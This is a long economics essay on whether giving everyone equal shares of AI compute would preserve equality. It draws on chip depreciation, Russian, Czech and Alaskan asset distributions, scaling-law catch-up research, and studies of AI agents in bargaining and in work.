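If everyone received a chip once, as a stock share, equality would fade even without trading, though people disagree about how fast. Fortune (2026) quotes an investment manager who says AI hardware loses its value in about three years, although the big technology companies write it off over five or six. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, replies that chips physically last much longer. Google Cloud kept its P100 chips in service for nine years, and only six of the 1,056 newer GPUs in a research cluster had to be replaced during the periods measured.

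Both can be right, because a chip's rental price falls long before the chip breaks. By Zeoli's figures, an A100 cost $4.10 an hour to rent in 2020 and between $1.02 and $1.58 six years later, a fall of about 18% a year. Running one costs about $0.40 an hour. If rents keep falling at that pace, an A100 will stop covering its running costs about twelve years after its launch, even if it still works.

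If rent falls 18% a year, after ten years it is 14% of what it was. Trammell and Patel cite an older estimate that GPUs lose 30% a year, which would leave only 3%. The decline is also uneven. One-year contracts for an H100 fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and were back at $2.35 five months later, so a person's share could gain or lose about a third of its value in a few months for reasons unrelated to anything they did.

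In the savers' model, the nine tenths who spent their income replaced their worn-out chips first. If they instead spent the rent and let the chips age, and the value of their holdings fell by 18% a year, the savers would own 99.9% of all compute after thirty years instead of 66%. Forgetting to set money aside for a replacement chip would do more damage than never saving for a second one, and many people would make that mistake.

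Because the AI frontier stays fixed in GPU World, people who use their own chips would lose less as their chips age. A B300 would give the same answers in 2050 as in 2040, and the models it ran would still be among the best. Its owner would lose rental income and fall in the ranking but would keep the same capability.

Ageing chips also shrink large fortunes. Someone who bought a million B300s and then stopped investing would, ten years later, collect the rent of about 140,000. A family can keep land for a century without doing anything, but it would have to keep buying chips to preserve a compute fortune, so every generation would need to be at least moderately careful.

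### A new allowance every year

A yearly allowance avoids the problem of old chips, since the issuer has to supply the tokens from current hardware. It also limits how unequal people's access to compute can get.

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the average holding. Giving everyone the same amount leaves all the gaps as they were. So if a government shares out a fraction *f* of all compute equally and the rest has a Gini coefficient of *G*, the gaps come only from the rest, and the coefficient for the total is

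(1 − *f*) × *G*.

Altman's example divides 8 of 20 quintillion tokens equally among everyone, so *f* is 0.4. If the market distributed the rest with Trammell and Patel's inequality of 0.95, overall inequality would be 0.57. Lowering it to 0.42, the level of American incomes before redistribution, would require dividing 56% of all compute equally.

The Gini coefficient for total compute could not exceed 0.6, however long people saved and traded. But the coefficient doesn't show how concentrated the compute is. If one person bought everything on the market, that person would control 60% of the world's compute and everyone else would have equal shares.

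The guarantee also depends on *f* staying the same, but *f* would fall as the world's output grew if the law promised each person a fixed number of tokens. If output grew tenfold to 200 quintillion tokens, *f* would fall to 0.04 and the coefficient would rise to 0.91, even though everyone still got a billion tokens.

A yearly allowance equalises how much compute people use but not how much of the data centres they own. People who save would keep buying data centres, and the government would buy or requisition part of the output for everyone else. Trammell and Patel argue similarly that a flat consumption tax, with the proceeds shared equally, would slow the concentration of capital, but that the most patient savers would still own all of it in the long run.

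To keep ownership spread out, a government would have to redistribute the chips or the shares in companies that own them. In the savers' model, suppose a yearly levy took 10% of everyone's compute and divided it equally, and the savers kept saving as before. Their share of the total would level off at about 27% and never reach 66%. With a 5% levy, it would level off at about 55%. Both are heavy taxes, and savers might respond by saving less or moving their chips abroad.

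Trammell and Patel mention a blunter method, a law requiring people to spend at least a set fraction of their wealth. Tokens that expire on 31 December would have this effect automatically, because nobody could hoard them. Trammell and Patel add that a maximum on spending might also be necessary, to stop the poorest from using up assets they will need for the rest of their lives. A ban on selling one's share serves the same purpose.

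### Ways around a ban on selling

Several post-communist countries gave people privatisation vouchers that they could sell, while Alaska Natives received company shares that they were not allowed to sell. A ban on selling compute shares would be unusually hard to enforce, because people could use their share on someone else's behalf without transferring it.

Leasing is the simplest way. Ernesto keeps his share and lets a company use it. If his tokens sell for $300 a year, a broker who wants a 20% return could pay him about $1,260 today for the next ten years of tokens. On paper he would still hold a full share. If the law banned leases, he could borrow $1,260 and let the lender run its own work on his account until he repaid the loan. A million people could also pool their allowances in a fund, and its manager would then control a million shares while owning no more than one.

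Stopping people from selling what their compute produces would be even harder. Ernesto could run one of Lucía's security tests on his own allowance and bill her for the report. He would in effect have sold her some compute, but he would also have done ordinary freelance work. Banning this would mean banning people from working with AI for money, which is close to the constant interference that Nozick predicted.

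*The Inequality We Might Want*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the ban further than most. It proposes "t-coins", a currency backed by computing capacity, which people would earn by contributing and could not give away or leave to their children. They could invest coins in projects, but nobody could own more than 20% of one. The essay acknowledges that a researcher could get around this limit by asking four friends to take 20% each, so that the five control the project as one person would. Its remedy is to have everyone's AI assistants talk to one another and share signs of collusion, while keeping legal activity private. The assistants would have to watch everything people do to know which parts were legal, although the essay says this isn't surveillance.

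A less intrusive rule would let people lease their shares but make any lease longer than a year unenforceable. A broker who paid Ernesto for ten years in advance would have no legal remedy if he changed his mind in the second year, so few brokers would make such a deal. Use could still become unequal within a year, because people could sell that year's tokens, but the rule would prevent the worst outcome, people signing away decades of compute during one bad month.

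### More people, and copies of people

The number of people who are entitled to a share will also change. If each person received a chip once and left it to their children, family size alone would make holdings unequal. A couple's only child would inherit two chips, and four siblings would get half a chip each. If their children married people from families of the same size and had the same number of children, the grandchildren would have four chips in one family and a quarter of a chip in the other, a sixteenfold difference. (This assumes that somebody replaces the chips as they wear out.)

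With a yearly allowance, every child could have a full share from birth, which would slightly shrink everyone else's. If the population grew by 1% a year and compute by 30%, each person would still get more compute every year. Over a century, though, a growing portion of the total would go to groups with many children. If a tenth of humanity grew by 2% a year while the rest stayed constant, that tenth would make up 45% of the population after a hundred years and receive 45% of the shared compute. Trammell and Patel expect this in any world that caps inequality, because a family that can no longer increase its part of the total by saving can still do so by having more children.

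Human reproduction is slow enough for an equal-shares scheme to adapt, but Alexander imagines that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let one person have a million children, all entitled to a basic income. Some authority would then have to limit how many children people may have, or at least how many the public must support.

Minds that run on computers would raise the same problem much faster, because anyone with enough hardware could copy one overnight. If each copy counted as a person, eight billion copies would cut every human's share in half, and the copies would need much of their own shares just to keep running. A government could divide the original's share among its copies. That would remove the reason to make copies for profit, but each of a million copies would get a millionth of a share, probably too little to run on. Or the government could give shares only to copies it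 had approved in advance, which would amount to requiring a birth permit.

The scheme could also reserve shares for humans. That would be easy while hardly anyone regards AI models as persons, and it would keep a developer from collecting ten thousand shares by registering ten thousand instances of its model. Iris scans like Worldcoin's would be enough to verify that applicants are human. But if some AI models could think and suffer as people do, the scheme would exclude the only applicants who need compute to stay alive.

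## What happened when other assets were divided equally

Governments have tried several of these rules on real assets. Russia gave citizens vouchers they could sell, and Czechoslovakia let people hand theirs to investment funds. The United States gave Alaska Natives company shares they couldn't sell, while the state of Alaska pays residents an equal dividend every year.

### Russia's vouchers

Between October 1992 and January 1993, each of 150 million Russians could collect a privatisation voucher from their local savings bank for 25 roubles, or about five cents. They collected almost 97% of the vouchers. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles and could be used only to bid for shares in state companies, but its owner could sell it. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, whose ideas had helped to shape the programme, report in *Privatizing Russia* (1993) that a market developed quickly. Moscow's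 largest exchange traded up to 100,000 vouchers a day, so a rich investor could easily assemble a large block. When the truck maker ZIL auctioned 30% of its shares, seven investors who seemed to have business ties with one another bought nearly all of them.

Many ordinary Russians never became shareholders. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* cites a poll near the end of the scheme in which 30% had sold their vouchers for cash, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing with them. How much sellers received depended heavily on when they sold. The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked* reports that the price rose from 3,950 roubles in March 1993 to nearly 50,000 a year later, partly because of inflation, and then fell to 20,000 in about ten weeks.

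Most of the shares were never distributed equally, so trading alone cannot explain the unequal ownership that followed. Each company's workers and managers could choose among several privatisation plans. In 78% of companies they chose the one that let them buy 51% of the shares, with full voting rights, at a price far below market value. Voucher holders then bid for about a fifth of the company. The table shows who owned the average company afterwards, according to a small survey that Boycko and colleagues report.

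| Owners | Share of the company |
|---|---|
| Managers | 17% |
| Other workers | 53% |
| Outsiders with large blocks | 9.5% |
| Other outsiders | 4.5% |
| The state | 16% |

Without voucher trading, the large outside investors would have struggled to acquire their 10% stake, but insiders would still have controlled the company. Managers had more power than their 17% stake gave them, because many persuaded workers to vote with them or signed formal agreements to vote the workers' shares.

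The loans-for-shares auctions of 1995 and 1996, which many people associate with Russian privatisation, came later and didn't use vouchers. The government borrowed about $800 million from well-connected businessmen and company managers, with stakes in 12 large companies as security. When it failed to repay, the lenders auctioned the stakes, usually to themselves. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but finds that the stakes made up only 8–10% of the Russian stock market. Eight of the 87 Russians on the 2008 Forbes list of billionaires had a connection to the auctions. The state gave away more in the voucher privatisation of one company, Gazprom, which transferred shares worth $2.5 billion at 1995 prices, including at least $1 billion to Gazprom's own managers and workers.

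So insider deals did the most to make ownership unequal, more than either voucher trading or loans-for-shares. This conclusion is based on counts of who held the shares, because better evidence is lacking. Brown, Earle and Gehlbach (2012), in *Privatization*, had records on tens of thousands of Russian manufacturers but no reliable information on which method the government had used to privatize each one.

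Insiders are also the reason people got so little for their vouchers, which sold for less than $10 in the first half of 1993. At auction prices, Russian manufacturers were worth about $100 per employee, compared with $100,000 in the United States. Boycko and colleagues thought outdated equipment explained only part of this gap. Buyers apparently expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99% of a company's value before outside shareholders got anything. If the buyers were right, selling a voucher for $10 was reasonable.

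Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they argued that it leads to massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders unless a country already has good institutions to restrain them. World Bank evaluators later suggested using vouchers only for minority stakes in companies where an investor with a reason to look after the business had already bought control, as Estonia had done.

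### Czechoslovakia's coupons

Czechoslovakia's first auctions took place in 1992. Citizens paid about $35 for a set of coupons, a fee meant to discourage people with little interest in taking part. They couldn't sell the coupons, but they could bid for shares themselves or assign some or all of their points to an investment fund in return for shares in the fund.

Most people chose a fund because the first round of privatisation offered nearly 1,500 companies and few people could tell a good one from a bad one. The authorities also favoured the funds, because when a company has a hundred thousand small shareholders, none of them has much reason to watch its managers. According to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996), about 8 million of the 10.4 million Czechs took part, and four years later some 15 funds owned two thirds of the shares on the Prague Stock Exchange.

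The ban on selling coupons therefore did little to keep control spread out. Someone who put all their points into a fund still had about the same claim on it as any other member, so ownership was much more equal than in Russia. But a few managers decided how to vote the shares of millions of people.

Those people got little in return. *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization*, a study of Czech and Russian funds, finds that the funds either failed to increase the value of their holdings or did not pass the gains on to their investors. Dividends were extremely low. Pistor and Spicer (1996), in *Investment Funds In Mass Privatization And Beyond*, report that many funds went out of business and others became holding companies or joined financial groups.

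One likely reason is how fund managers were paid. Suppose a manager receives 2% of the fund's value each year. If she makes one of its companies worth $1 million more, her annual fee rises by $20,000. If she instead gets that company to overpay by $100,000 for supplies from a business she secretly owns, she keeps the $100,000. Fund members could have stopped such deals only by noticing them and acting together, and each member had too little at stake to bother.

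Russian funds gathered fewer vouchers than Czech ones and had less power. Galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* puts their share of all vouchers at 23.2%, but their stake in the privatised companies at only about 6%. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 of these funds and concluded that they had little influence because insiders dominated the companies. Pooling did not give small holders a strong voice in either country, because fund managers held the power in the Czech Republic and company managers held it in Russia.

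### Alaska Native shares

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 settled land claims that had been open since the United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867. The settlement was worth nearly $1 billion and over 44 million acres, according to a White House file in the Reagan Library. Congress had Alaska Natives form regional and village corporations to hold most of the money and land, and made them the shareholders. With about 80,000 shareholders, the settlement came to roughly $12,000 and 550 acres per person.

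Shareholders couldn't sell their stock or use it as security for a loan, and creditors couldn't seize it even in bankruptcy. The original act would have lifted these restrictions after 20 years, in 1991. As that date approached, Native leaders asked Congress to keep them, according to *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*. Under Congress's 1987 amendments, the restrictions continue unless a corporation's shareholders vote to end them, and the corporations have kept them.

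The ban has therefore done what its supporters wanted. Outsiders couldn't buy up the shares while people were poor, which they could do in Russia, and the land stayed with Native corporations. But the original act had promised shareholders that from 1991 they could sell for a fair price. Those who had counted on that money lost the right to sell unless a majority agreed. Nozick's defenders expect a government to break promises like this when it tries to preserve a pattern of distribution.

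The act also limited shares to people born by 18 December 1971, so within fifty years a large part of the community had none of their own. Anchorage Daily News' *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes UIC, a village corporation with more than 3,000 owners. Its original shareholders got 100 shares each. A younger man named Gatten had ten, inherited from his mother, which gave him a tenth of an original shareholder's votes. He also couldn't apply for a plot of land under a UIC programme for original shareholders.

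The 1987 amendments let corporations issue new shares to descendants if existing shareholders agree, but this reduces those shareholders' dividends. If a corporation with 1,000 shareholders gives equal shares to 1,000 descendants, each original shareholder's dividend falls by half. A shareholder with several children might still gain from the change, but one without children would only lose. The same article, as run by Alaska Public Media, calls this dilution one of the biggest obstacles. Many corporations offer descendants jobs and scholarships instead of shares.

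### The Alaska dividend

Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in the Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976. The state first planned to pay larger dividends to longer-term residents. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* describes a 1980 law that would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. Someone who had lived there since statehood would have received about $1,050, while someone who had lived there for one year would have received $50. The US Supreme Court struck down the law, and in 1982 the state paid every eligible resident $1,000.

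Payments have been equal ever since, but their size has varied widely from year to year. The amounts up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 |
| 1984 | $331 |
| 2000 | $1,964 |
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

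A person who qualified every year has received about $55,000 in total. Children qualify too, so the dividend has no equivalent of the 1971 cut-off. But the state paid only 84% of the population in 2024. The rest included people who had arrived too recently, had certain criminal convictions or didn't apply.

Since 1989, Alaskans have been allowed to sign over their dividends only to government agencies. The same rule for compute would stop a broker from paying Ernesto today for his next ten years of tokens. But since 1998, a private creditor who wins in court has been able to take up to 80% of an Alaskan's dividend.

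Alaska's dividend doesn't seem to have made people give up work. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had similar employment before the dividend began in 1982. They found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably worked fewer hours, while others found jobs because their neighbours had more money to spend. An equal grant of compute might have different effects, since people could use it to do their work or to compete with other workers.

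For more than three decades, a legal formula largely determined Alaska's dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue fell sharply, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it. The state's highest court upheld the veto a year later, ruling that the dividend must compete with other spending in the budget. The legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations since 2017, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024).

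Alaska's governor proposed a dividend of about $3,900 for 2025. Legislators approved $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) calls the smallest in the state's history after inflation. The 2026 payment was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). In *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, calculates that the formula would again have paid about $3,900. He says the cuts now bring in more money for the state budget than any other source.

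Keithley quotes the Alaskan economist Matthew Berman, who has called such a cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A loss of $2,700 is about 14% of a $20,000 income but only about 1% of a $200,000 income. The cuts hurt the poor most even though everyone's payment remained equal. Cutting an equal compute allowance would also hurt the poor most, because rich people could buy tokens to replace what they lost.

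### How far the comparison goes

Chips lose value with age much faster than land or company shares do. If rents keep falling by 18% a year, a B300 will earn about 2% of its original rent after 20 years. A 20-year ban on selling, like the one in the 1971 act, would therefore end when the chips were almost worthless.

The rapid ageing of chips also limits how much someone can gain by buying up other people's shares cheaply. On Treisman's figures, a basket of Russian shares bought in November 1995 was worth about 35 times as much in May 2008. A basket of chips would have lost over 90% of its rental income in the same time. People could lose more by selling their right to future compute allowances, and Alaska's ban on assigning dividends would be a better model for preventing that than a ban on selling chips.

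Russia's experience with insiders probably carries over better. Most people would hold their compute in someone else's data centre, and the operator would be in a similar position to a Russian factory manager. Suppose a chip rents for $1.20 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run. An operator who charged the owner $1 for electricity, cooling and repairs would cut the owner's hourly income from $0.80 to $0.20, and the owner would have trouble proving that the bill was too high. Someone owed a fixed number of tokens from a named model would be harder to cheat, because tokens are easy to count. A regulator would also have only a few large operators to watch, instead of 16,000 privatised companies, but an unhappy owner would have few other operators to choose from.

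A small piece of compute is also more useful than a small piece of a factory. A Russian with a hundred-thousandth of ZIL could only hope for a dividend, whereas Lucía could put a single B300 to work the same day. So people would have more reason to keep their shares than Russians had. But chips do more when people share them, so most people would probably join a pool, as most Czechs did.

Whether members of a compute pool would fare better than the Czechs depends on how easily they could leave. Czechs who swapped their coupons for fund shares had no coupons left to take to another fund, and might not find out for years that the managers were bad. Members of a compute pool would notice within hours if their tokens stopped arriving. If they received a new allowance every January and couldn't sign away future ones, they could take the next one elsewhere, and a badly run pool would lose their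 compute within a year.

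## Whether equal compute would give people equal power

Even if a scheme still gave everyone the same amount of compute in 2060, some people could be much more powerful than others. They would own other things that matter, and they could combine their share with other people's. The gain from combining shares depends on how useful extra compute is. If the tenth chip adds little to what the first can do, giving each person one chip would bring people much closer to equality.

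### A training lead that grows and then shrinks

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that extra compute eventually improves models very little. It compares two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training a model. One keeps the same budget forever, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year, roughly as the leading labs have done.

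They score each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. If a developer uses *C* operations for training, the loss is

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7. Halving the part above 1.7 takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Both developers also benefit from progress that they didn't pay for. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms let each operation do as much as 2.8 did the year before. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the big spender's grows 14-fold. The table applies the formula to both.

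| Years after the start | Big spender's budget | Loss with $1,000 | Big spender's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

At first the gap widens because the big spender improves faster. But the big spender soon gets close to 1.7, where more money hardly helps, while the small developer still has plenty of room to improve. The gap is widest after

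ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years.

Gundlach and colleagues think $1,000 was enough for a leading model in 2017, so the advantage over a $1,000 developer would have peaked around 2020. The advantage over a developer with GPT-2's budget, perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, would have peaked in the early to mid 2020s. With an older estimate of how quickly loss falls with compute, the peak comes about ten years after the start.

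The ten-year row is fairly realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of compute for a frontier training run at about $500 million. Nobody could afford the spending in the twenty-year row, but if a big spender stopped earlier, the small developer would catch up sooner.

The result assumes that both developers train on the same kind of text and get every improvement in algorithms, and that loss measures something people care about. I worry about the last assumption more for competitive uses than for chat, and Gundlach and colleagues have similar doubts.

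Very few words in a text depend on arithmetic, so a model that learns the rules of arithmetic barely lowers its loss but gains an important ability. Developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks, and the limits of predicting human text may not apply to this kind of training.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. The gap between the best models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed a lot on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

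Most holders of an equal share would only want to run a model, and they would catch up sooner than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold each year, until the budget can run the best model available.

### Abilities with and without a ceiling

In a follow-up a year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and two colleagues found that whether a small developer catches up depends on the metric. They prove that if a score has a maximum, such as 100% on an exam, the small developer always catches up in the long run. If a score can rise forever, the gap normally persists unless the score grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

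The gap between two models can be large on one measure and small on another. Suppose two developers start level with GPT-4 in 2023, and the length of task that the leader's model completes half the time doubles every seven months. The other developer has a fixed budget and, on the paper's growth rates, advances at 55% of that speed. After ten years, the leader's model could handle tasks about 200 times as long as the other model could. But on a task that takes a person one hour, the leader's model would succeed almost every time, and the other model would succeed 97% of the time.

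Whether the gap matters therefore depends on the user. Someone who wants a competent letter to the tax office would hardly notice it, while a company that wants AI to run a five-year engineering project would pay a lot for the better model. Similarly, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, but it would still lose to a stronger engine on a bigger computer.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that scale explains most of the performance of the best models, and that its share rose from 77% to 88%. It also reports that the compute needed to reach one modest benchmark score fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold counting small developers.

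### What freezing the frontier does

Anyone can download open-weight models, so their lag behind closed models shows how far behind people without a leading lab's budget are. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

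Public tests may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

Open models will stay a few months behind the best closed models for as long as the frontier keeps advancing. The newsletter Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. If the frontier stopped advancing, as GPU World assumes, open models could close the gap within about a year.

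The freeze also removes the best reason to pool compute, which is to train a large model. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. If a million people pooled their B300s and ran them at a third of peak speed, they could do that much training in three and a half days, but in GPU World they would gain nothing from it.

Without the freeze, every city of a million people and every large company could try to train a better model. Whoever succeeded could use it to win customers, find security holes or design the next model. Fogelson and colleagues note that leading companies may keep their improvements secret. If some progress remained shared, smaller developers would eventually catch up on abilities that have a ceiling, but this could take decades. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a small group could accumulate power while its lead lasted.

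Diminishing returns might slow the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the next generation of models will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion to train, and companies may stop increasing their spending if revenue doesn't grow too. But equal shares would be least stable just before that point, when a slightly larger pool of compute could still produce a clearly better model.

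### More tokens for the same model

If models were frozen, people could still use extra compute to let a model think longer, try again or work on more things at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by giving six models far more tokens than testers usually allow and letting them submit answers repeatedly.

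| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

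A person with medical questions would gain almost nothing from a larger share of compute, while a mathematician might gain a lot. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems and the models differed widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra tokens helped about twice as much when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. People with a new problem often can't provide that feedback.

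Lucía works in a field where extra compute helps. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. One B300 could run an attempt of that size in about 14 hours, if the workload resembled the agent steps described earlier. In the same time, a rival with ten chips could run ten such attempts or a single much longer one.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally reach higher scores with large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. Better models may therefore make unequal compute matter more on hard problems and less on easy ones.

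These tests give a model one problem at a time. A company with 10,000 B300s could instead test 10,000 websites at once, and the last website would benefit as much as the first. When work can be split up like this, returns on extra compute diminish only when the company runs out of customers.

### Maria and her landlord in court

Frazier's fear of a "tokenocracy" is most serious where one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose Maria, the taqueria owner in his example, and the landlord who wants to evict her both use the same model. The case file contains the same number of useful points for each side, and each time the model reads the file, it finds half of the remaining useful points.

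Maria has enough tokens for four readings, so she finds 94% of her points. If the landlord has ten times as many, he gets forty readings and finds practically all of his. His advantage looks small in this case, but its size depends on how long the file is.

Fogelson and colleagues describe a formula, used for rating players in games, that turns strength into a chance of winning. If the two sides have strengths *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*), as in a lottery where each side holds tickets in proportion to its strength. In the table, each side's strength is the fraction of points it finds.

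| Case | Maria finds | Landlord finds | Maria's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short file, equal tokens | 94% | 94% | 50% |
| Short file, landlord has ten times as many | 94% | 100% | 48% |
| File ten times as long, equal tokens | 24% | 24% | 50% |
| File ten times as long, landlord has ten times as many | 24% | 94% | 21% |
| File a hundred times as long, landlord has ten times as many | 3% | 24% | 10% |

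In the short case, the landlord's extra tokens hardly matter because both sides run out of things to find. In the longest case, neither side comes close to finding everything, and Maria's chance is close to one in eleven, which is what it would be if strength rose in proportion to tokens.

Real judges don't decide cases by lottery, and one decisive point can outweigh fifty weak ones. Still, the example suggests that a court could limit the number of pages, since a landlord with more tokens has an incentive to make the file longer. Or it could give both sides the same token budget for the case, whatever they own.

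Maria would also benefit if compute became more abundant, provided the file stayed the same length. If both sides had ten times as many tokens, the medium-length case would turn out like the short one. Her chance would rise from 21% to 48%, even though the landlord would still have ten times as many tokens as she did.

Abundant compute doesn't help people who have less than their rivals when only the first to finish is rewarded. Suppose software companies pay whoever reports a security hole first, and search speed is proportional to compute. A rival with ten times Lucía's compute would beat her ten times out of eleven. If everyone's compute doubled, both would find holes sooner, but her odds of being first would stay the same.

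### When agents bargain

Experiments on negotiation show that a better agent gives people an advantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a one-week market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel run kept secret from participants, Anthropic varied which model represented them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that people represented by Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, got objectively better results than those with Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Those with the weaker agent didn't realise they were losing out.

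That last finding is worrying for any scheme that promises equal tokens without specifying the model. People complain when they run out of tokens, but they can't complain that a weaker model got them a worse deal if they never see the better one.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the open model Qwen got better prices than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. The seller's choice of model affected the outcome more than the buyer's did.

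*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts. The models rarely failed to reach a deal or accepted a loss, but some did much better than others, and a model's advantage depended on its opponent. When GPT-5.2 bargained with itself, the buyer got 37.9% of the gains. Two people with the same model and the same compute could therefore get unequal results because one was buying and the other selling.

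### The same tool in different hands

Equal access to AI could narrow or widen the gaps between more and less skilled people. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support staff at a software company resolved about 15% more problems per hour when they had an AI assistant. Inexperienced and less skilled workers gained the most, and the best workers gained little. The assistant had learned from past conversations, so it probably passed on what the best workers already knew.

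An experiment in Kenya had the opposite result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average it made no clear difference, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by roughly 15%, while those who had been struggling did roughly 8% worse. These owners all had the same adviser, but each had to choose what to ask and which suggestions to follow.

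Both studies used much weaker models than those of 2026, and a good agent may now need less guidance. But it still seems plausible that AI narrows gaps when the task is fixed and the tool supplies the missing skill, and can widen them when users must decide what is worth doing.

People would also remain useful where agents fail. *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) observes that agents tend to do a task more cheaply than people or not at all, so spending more on them soon stops helping. METR (2026), which tests AI agents, has proposed measuring the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget and people are better value above it, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. A rich rival of Lucía's who had reached that budget would spend the next dollar on an expert instead of tokens, and equal compute would not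 prevent that.

Skill would matter much less if AI could do everything. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which compute can replace people in all work. Until then, compute and skill may multiply each other. Suppose a person's output is the square root of the product of their compute and skill, and that Lucía and Ernesto each have 100 units of compute. If her skill is 4 and his is 1, she produces 20 and he produces 10. Once AI can do all the essential work, compute and skill are added instead. If her skill is then worth 4 units of compute and his is worth 1, she produces 104 and he produces 101.

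In Restrepo's model, wages then shrink to a negligible share of income, so dividing compute equally would make incomes nearly equal. An equal division couldn't do that in GPU World, where wages would still be a significant part of income.

### Land, robots and legal authority

The same model shows why chips alone might not be enough. Much work is physical, and when machines do it, Restrepo counts the energy they use as part of compute. If everyone got an equal share of chips but a few companies owned the power stations and robots, those companies could charge for whatever was scarce. Ernesto's agents could design a house for him in an afternoon, but he would still need land, materials and equipment to lift them.

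Data would be unequal too. A bank has repayment records for millions of customers, and an insurer has decades of claims. If Lucía and the bank asked the same model the same question about a risky borrower, she could get a worse answer because she has no records to give it. She could buy some data or collect her own, but the bank has little reason to sell its best data.

Other advantages come from the law. Even if Maria wins her case, the landlord still owns the building and may refuse to renew her lease. A tax inspector can demand her accounts, but she has no such power over the inspector. Compute helps people use the rights they have and could make officials easier to challenge, but it doesn't give anyone a licence, a vote in parliament or the right to send the police.

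### Pooling for power

Groups could turn equal shares into very unequal power by pooling compute, even if nobody sold or saved any. If nine neighbours lent Maria their tokens, she would have as many as a landlord with ten shares. A tenants' union with 10,000 members could lend this many to every member in court, since few would have cases at the same time. Workers, patients and small businesses could also pool compute, and this may be the best use of an equal share for people who have little else.

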